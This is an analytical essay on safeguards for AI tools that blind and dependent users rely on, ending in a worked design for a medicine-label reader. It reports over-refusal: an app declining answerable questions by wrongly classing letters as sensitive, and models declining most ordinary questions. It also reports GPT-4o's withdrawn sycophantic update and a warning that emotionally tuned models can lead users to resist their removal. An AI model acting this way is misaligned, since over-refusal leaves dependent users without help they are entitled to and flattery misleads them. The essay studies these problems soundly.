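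None of this helps if the company runs out of money. Second Sight was close to collapse when it cut its staff. For products with no substitute, a regulator could require the company to set aside money for support before the first sale, and to deposit its software with a third party that would release it if the company failed. These requirements would make some products more expensive and might stop others from reaching blind people, so they should depend on how badly a sudden end to support would hurt users.

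The strongest argument against continuity is that some products ought to end. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and families have sued over suicides that followed long conversations with the model. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. In that case, users' protests would be partly a symptom of the problem, and a company that kept the model running because of them would be prolonging the harm.

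A company can end a product gradually. Doctors who want a patient to come off a sedative usually lower the dose over weeks, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. A company could similarly close an AI companion to new users, remove its most harmful behaviour at once, and give existing users time and help to leave. If the product is encouraging people to hurt themselves and the company can't fix it, the company should switch it off immediately and ensure that anyone who opens the app can reach a person.

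### Companion laws in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, followed in January 2026. Both protect adults as well as children, unlike many proposals that followed the lawsuits over teenagers. The two laws apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a human relationship, so they leave out ordinary customer service bots. California also excludes smart speakers that neither keep up a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

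New York requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California likewise requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to publish it. They have to tell an adult that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They have to repeat this every three hours, and suggest a break, only for users they know are children. From July 2027, companies must report each year on how often they refer people to crisis services. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation,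 whichever is more.

The crisis procedures could save lives. The reminders that a companion is software seem less useful against dependence, because a person can know this and still have nobody else to talk to. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would miss many people who were slowly replacing their friends with a companion.

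Neither law requires a company to check whether its users are becoming more isolated, or to give notice before it withdraws a companion or changes its personality. Requiring notice and a right to export would cost little and would help people whose companion closes, whether for good reasons or bad.

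## Safeguards that vary with the user

A company can make a product's errors less dangerous without withdrawing the product. An app that reads labels can decline to guess at a blurred one, show that other models read it differently, or pass it to a person. Each of these has a drawback for the user, usually a delay. Many of the usual safeguards also work only if the user can look at the original, so they help blind people least.

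A company can sometimes offer this help without knowing who is dependent. It should take care with a photo of a medicine box no matter who took it, and it can give everyone a button to reach a human reader without harming people who never press it.

### When a model should decline to answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points, and declining is worth 0. A model whose answer has probability *q* of being right should give it only if

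*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty for a mistake about a shirt is 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a 10-point penalty for a mistake about a food label, that threshold rises to 91%, and with a 100-point penalty, perhaps for a mistake about a medicine, it rises to 99%.

But declining is worse than 0 for someone who has nobody else to ask. If going without an answer costs *r* points, the condition becomes

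*q* > (*k* − *r*) / (1 + *k*)

With *k* at 10 and *r* at 2, the model should now answer when it is at least 73% likely to be right, down from 91%. Dependence can raise both *k* and *r*, so making a model decline more often just because the user is blind would be a mistake.

Many models decline to answer too rarely, and crude remedies make them decline far too often. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a technique for reducing hallucinations that compares a model's predictions for a photo with its predictions for a distorted copy. Nine models using the standard version declined only 3 of 21,816 questions about photos of food. One simple fix, which added permission to decline only when the model was processing the real photo, made one of the models decline about three-quarters of the questions, many of them without good reason. A more careful version was tested on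 512 questions from blind people, about a third of them unanswerable. It scored higher than the standard technique for all nine models, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 10 or 100 points.

A test that contains only unanswerable questions would give a high score to a model that calls every question unanswerable. In *VisionTrap* (2025), the model LLaVA recognised about 97% of unanswerable questions, but it also called almost all the ordinary ones unanswerable.

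Small changes in how an option to decline is worded can affect how often a model chooses it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on questions about foggy scenes and included such an option. In thick fog, one model chose it 85% of the time when it was worded "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but only 53% of the time when it was worded "I don't know". The wording made little difference for two other models.

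The app in the two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues declined about 11% of the questions it could have answered. Nearly half of these refusals involved text, mostly because the model classified the content as sensitive. It refused to read one participant's letter but read another's in full, including details of his salary. The app also guessed at text that was unreadable.

Asking for another photo is often better than declining. In the study of Be My AI by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, extra photos solved 66% of the cases where the first photo missed the necessary information or left it unreadable. But the user has to do the extra work. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, asked the AI how to improve the picture, and still didn't get a clear one.

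Specific directions would make it easier for blind users to retake a photo. *Right this way* (2024) introduced a test of whether models can tell a blind user which way to move the camera. In 68% of its examples, the correct direction was left or right, which is easy to say and follow. After two or three failed attempts, though, an app should stop asking for photos and offer another way to get the information.

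### Nine descriptions of one photo

Models often contradict each other, or themselves, about the same picture. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether blind people could use these contradictions to find errors. Their system sent each picture three times to each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and merged the nine descriptions into one. The merged description might list a table top as "marble or glass or wood", with the number of descriptions that gave each material. The system also summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

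Fifteen blind people, some of whom could perceive light, each judged nine pictures. They heard a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged version with its summary for the other three. They had four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
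| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The number of false alarms more than doubled with the merged version, but their share of the claims in the first two rows fell from 22% to about 13%, so people weren't simply distrusting everything. With a single description, they had little to judge it by except its tone and level of detail. One participant judged a description of a bar chart very reliable because it sounded factual, although it contained some of the worst errors in the study.

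The gain would probably be smaller in daily life, because Chen and colleagues chose pictures likely to cause disagreement and told people to look for mistakes. Nine descriptions also contain more claims to question than one, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, but most found the full list exhausting because they had to remember each description while listening to the next. For a medicine label, an app could compare the descriptions in the background and interrupt only if the models disagreed about the name or dose. The user would hear one sentence instead of nine descriptions. Either way, the user gives up some privacy because the photo goes to three companies instead of one.

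### Asking people to think again

Some products make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking them to answer first. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested them on people who were using advice from a simulated AI to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. When the AI named the wrong ingredient as the main source of carbohydrates, people who saw ordinary explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who also had to stop and think.

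Participants also found the system more complex. They were best at resisting wrong advice when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. A company that measures success by user ratings would have a reason to remove the feature.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and those who considered changes accepted it most often, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research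 in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

Asking users to answer first, or making them pause, seems even less suited to a blind person with a medicine box. She can't see the label, so she has no answer of her own to give, and extra time to look at it doesn't help. It would be more useful to ask what she expects the box to contain, because she may know what her doctor prescribed. The app should read the label without using her reply and then compare the two, because the model might otherwise just agree with her.

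Explanations can make people trust an answer more, which is good only when the answer is right. When Kim and colleagues gave 308 people correct answers without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78%. Sources are a better but imperfect safeguard. In a smaller study by the same team, participants checked sources 30 times and still ended up with the model's wrong answer four of those times.

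### Touch, barcodes and Braille

The best checks use evidence that the model didn't use. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues said that when models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, he could settle it by holding the bottle. An app could mention details that people can feel, such as whether pills are tablets or capsules, though this wouldn't distinguish two strengths of the same capsule.

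An app can distinguish them by looking up the barcode in a reliable database. The barcode takes some practice to find, and it doesn't contain the pharmacist's instructions for a particular patient or show whether somebody put the wrong strip of tablets back in the box.

European Union law requires drug makers to print a medicine's name in Braille on the outer packaging. Users can read the label without a phone and without revealing anything to anyone, but most blind people don't read Braille. The label costs the manufacturer very little per box, whereas every check by photo takes some of the user's time.

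Asking the user to confirm what the app has read is a weaker check. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app for handwritten prescriptions in rural Bangladesh. When a reading is uncertain, the app suggests a medicine and asks the user to answer yes or no. During testing, the author rejected 18 of 28 suggestions but wrongly accepted dantrolene, a muscle relaxant, for a line that meant ketorolac, a painkiller. The author could compare the suggestion with the handwriting, but a blind user or someone who can't read could not.

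The app has another safeguard that does suit them. It displays "Good to go" only if it can read every line, so the user doesn't mistake a partial check for a complete one.

### A person to call, and a warning people can use

A person reading a label for the user can ask them to turn the box and can admit to being unsure. A three-minute call costs £1 if the person answering earns £20 an hour, which would be expensive for every tin of soup. Human help becomes much cheaper if the app can detect which labels it is likely to misread and pass on only those. If that is one label in ten, the average cost falls to 10p per label.

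Volunteers cost less, but the company can't be sure that one will be available or know how to read a dose. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recount that in VizWiz's early days, users sent a photo and a question, and volunteers often replied late. Live video is faster but exposes more of the user's home. Someone embarrassed about a messy kitchen may be happy to send a still photo of a label, so the app should offer that too. For medicines, a pharmacist would be better than a volunteer, because pharmacists have a professional duty of confidentiality and can answer follow-up questions.

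Warnings cost companies much less than staff do, so companies will be tempted to rely on them. If a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" accompanies every answer, it doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that tested this warning on medical students, who can open a textbook if they start to doubt an answer. In a 2025 experiment with 400 people, Jessica Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer and two similar measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on a model.

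Someone with no alternative can only ignore a general warning or go without help. That probably helps explain why so many blind people would use AI alone for medicine labels despite Be My AI's warnings. A useful warning states the problem and the next step, such as "I can read the name but not the strength. Press here to send this photo to a pharmacist." If no pharmacist is available, the warning should say when one will be.

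Warnings also become less effective when they are too frequent, because a user who has dismissed 20 trivial or false warnings may dismiss an important one too. The Bangladeshi app often warned about trivial interactions, such as that between a stomach medicine and vitamin D, and it once misread a syrup as morphine and raised three false alarms.

### Testing with the people who will depend on it

An accurate answer can still fail the user. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, ten blind and low-vision people asked questions about digital 3D models, and a researcher acting as the AI answered from a script. The participants then built the objects in clay. Accurate descriptions could leave out a feature that people didn't know to ask about, which became a problem when they wanted to change the design. Similarly, a medicine app could get the name right but never mention the allergy warning, and a test that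 only compared its answers with the label would miss the omission.

Small studies like this one are good at revealing faults in a design, but they can't show that serious errors are rare. If an app gives *n* answers in a test and makes no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. It takes 300 answers without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The app tends to fail in the same way on photos from the same person, so the company also needs to test it with many different people.

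Companies should report the results by group and include how often the app declined to answer. Otherwise an app could achieve a very low average error rate by refusing nearly every photo from a man with a tremor, even though this would make the app practically useless to him.

A company can test an AI with people who would depend on it without exposing them to its errors. If it has human readers, they can keep answering users while the AI reads the same photos without showing its answers. The company can then release the feature to a few hundred people, check every answer about a medicine, and expand only if the results hold up. Be My Eyes likewise started its test of Be My AI with a small group. With a slow release, a rare error hurts fewer people before somebody finds it, but those still waiting go without the feature.

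### Monitoring what happens to users

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, already requires financial firms to monitor customers' outcomes and identify any group, including vulnerable customers, that fares worse than others. Under the regulator's 2021 guidance, vulnerable customers should have outcomes as good as everyone else's. Firms may need to treat them differently to achieve this, for example by giving a bereaved customer more time on the phone.

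The authority defines vulnerability broadly. Poor health, a recent divorce, low savings and weak digital skills can all contribute, and about half of British adults have at least one such characteristic. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service has to include the chatbot in this monitoring, but a company that offers an app for reading labels doesn't have the same duty.

The company could still copy the method by measuring how long each group takes to get a usable answer, how often people give up, and how many wrong answers they receive. Counting only complaints would badly underestimate the errors, because users miss so many of them, so the company would also have to recheck a random sample of photos, with the users' permission. In Be My AI's 2023 test, checking one description in a hundred would have meant about 250 checks a day. People may be less willing to share photos of medicines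 than of soup, and the company would have to allow for that.

### How would the product know?

The simplest way to learn who needs help is to ask. Questions about needs, such as "Can you check the label yourself?" or "Would you like me to read every word?", are better than questions about diagnoses because two people with the same eye disease may need different things. But people who lose their sight late in life may not think of themselves as disabled, and someone who can't read won't find the question on a settings page. Some people will also refuse to answer because they don't want a company to know. European law treats health data as especially sensitive, and companies usually need explicit consent to use it.

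Telling the model about a user's limitations can make its answers worse, as it did with Claude 3 Opus in an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. A company should therefore use what people declare about themselves to set the safeguards, and pass it to the model only if tests show that this improves the answers.

A separate product avoids some of these problems. When someone downloads an app for blind people, the company learns most of what it needs to know about them, and it can test the app with blind people from the start. But a small product may get new models later than a popular one, and many dependent people will use the popular one anyway. An older person may also resent a "senior" version that lacks many of the features.

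Companies could instead infer dependence from behaviour, as OpenAI already does with age. In January 2026, it began estimating whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as when they were active and how long they had had an account. An adult whom the system mistakes for a child can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. This may be a minor nuisance for most people, but it requires a well-framed photo, which blind people find difficult to take.

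Inferring which users depend heavily on an AI will produce many false positives when the group is small. Suppose 20,000 of a chatbot's million users can't check a photo by eye. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 18,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly. If a flag only makes the app offer a human reader, the mistakes do little damage. If it makes the app refuse medical questions, 49,000 people get worse service for no reason, and so do many of the 18,000 who most needed an answer.

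Behaviour also doesn't show clearly why someone relies on a chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that reliance varied between individuals and that prior trust in chatbots helped to predict it. The records of someone who trusts a chatbot too much could look the same as those of someone who has no way to check its answers.

The last option is to protect everyone by default. Nobody has to disclose anything, and the farmer is protected even if the company doesn't know who depends on its AI. Linking each safeguard to a task, such as photographing a medicine, spares most users the precautions they don't need.

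That seems the best starting point. Users could then adjust the safeguards, for example by asking for spoken directions or choosing to call a pharmacist instead of a volunteer. If the system infers something about a user, it should use that inference only to offer additional help. The old child-resistant caps showed that people may bypass a precaution that gets in their way, so the company should also let users turn most safeguards off and should track how many do.

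### What developers tell their models

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to be condescending or patronising. Since October 2025, it has also discouraged them from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible for most users, but dependence on the AI changes how much worse one answer is than another. For someone who can't check a label, a hedged wrong answer may be almost as dangerous as a confident one. For one man who wanted to understand the buttons above his plane seat, an inaccurate answer was better than none.

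Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for more care in consumer apps, because vulnerable people may be using them. It also warns against condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the user's choice. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

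Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would work best across all of them. This protective default works well when one answer can suit everybody, such as asking a widower what else he is taking before discussing his pills. It works less well when the safest answer for a few people would be tiresome for everyone else.

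Neither document sets a maximum error rate for people who can't check an answer. Both govern what a model should write, and a model that follows them perfectly can still misread a label. The deployer has to decide how accurate the reading must be and who answers users' calls.

### A medicine-label reader, from threshold to fallback

Suppose a company's app warns blind users not to scan medicines, and the company wants to replace the warning with a feature that reads the labels. It first has to decide how accurate the feature must be. In the earlier example of a blind woman who lives alone, the app was worth using for medicines only if it was wrong less than about 1.8% of the time, assuming she caught half of the errors. But people tend to check less as an app improves, so the company should assume she catches none, which lowers the limit to about 0.9%.

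To be 95% confident of meeting the accuracy standard, the company could collect 2,000 answers about medicines in photos taken by blind people and allow at most ten to be wrong. Any error in a medicine's name, strength or instructions would make an answer wrong. Human readers could answer the real questions during the test.

The feature would look for a barcode first. If it couldn't find one, or if the user wanted the pharmacist's instructions, it would read the text and answer only when the important words were clear. Otherwise it would explain how to take a better photo, and after a second failure it would offer a person. With invented numbers, 1,000 labels might go like this:

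| | Labels received | Answered | Wrong | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photo | 1,000 | 700 | 4 | 300 |
| Second photo, with directions | 300 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Pharmacist or trained reader | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The app is wrong in six of its 900 answers, or 0.7%, which is under the limit. If it had answered from the 300 poor photos and got a quarter of them wrong, as the best model did with flawed photos of groceries, it would have made 75 mistakes on those alone. At £1 a call, the human readers cost £80, or 8p per label.

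A real prototype shows how hard it is to choose when the app should decline. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) describes a system that reads prescriptions entirely on a phone, so the photo never reaches a company. The system rejects a photo if its text-recognition software isn't confident enough. In a test on 49 photos of 15 made-up prescriptions, it found 67% of the medicines with this rule and 95% without it, and invented none either way. For handwriting, the rule cut the number found from 41 of 45 to 20.

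The rule therefore looks much too strict, but one person wrote all the handwritten prescriptions, and someone else's writing might produce the dangerous errors the rule is meant to stop. The system also got the frequency or duration wrong for three of the 51 medicines it found with the rule in place, or about 6%, which is far above the limit for our feature. It took about a minute per photo, which is a long wait but may be worth it to keep a diagnosis private.

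Jayaraman designed the system to leave a medicine out when in doubt, because the user still has the paper prescription. This reasoning doesn't work for a blind user, who can't see that the paper lists three medicines when the app has read out two. Our feature would have to announce that it had found three lines and could read only two.

After release, the company would recheck a sample of answers every week and compare error rates across groups of users. If the rate for any group rose above 0.9%, the company would send that group's medicine labels straight to the human readers until it had fixed the problem. The man with the tremor would probably need more calls than anyone else, and the company should budget for them instead of limiting everyone to the same number.

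Nobody read the remaining 20 labels. Some of the users couldn't reach a reader, and others didn't want one to know what they were taking. The app should tell these users which words it couldn't read and when the nearest pharmacy opens. The company should count the unread labels as failures too, because missing a dose of heart medicine can harm a person as badly as taking the wrong tablet.
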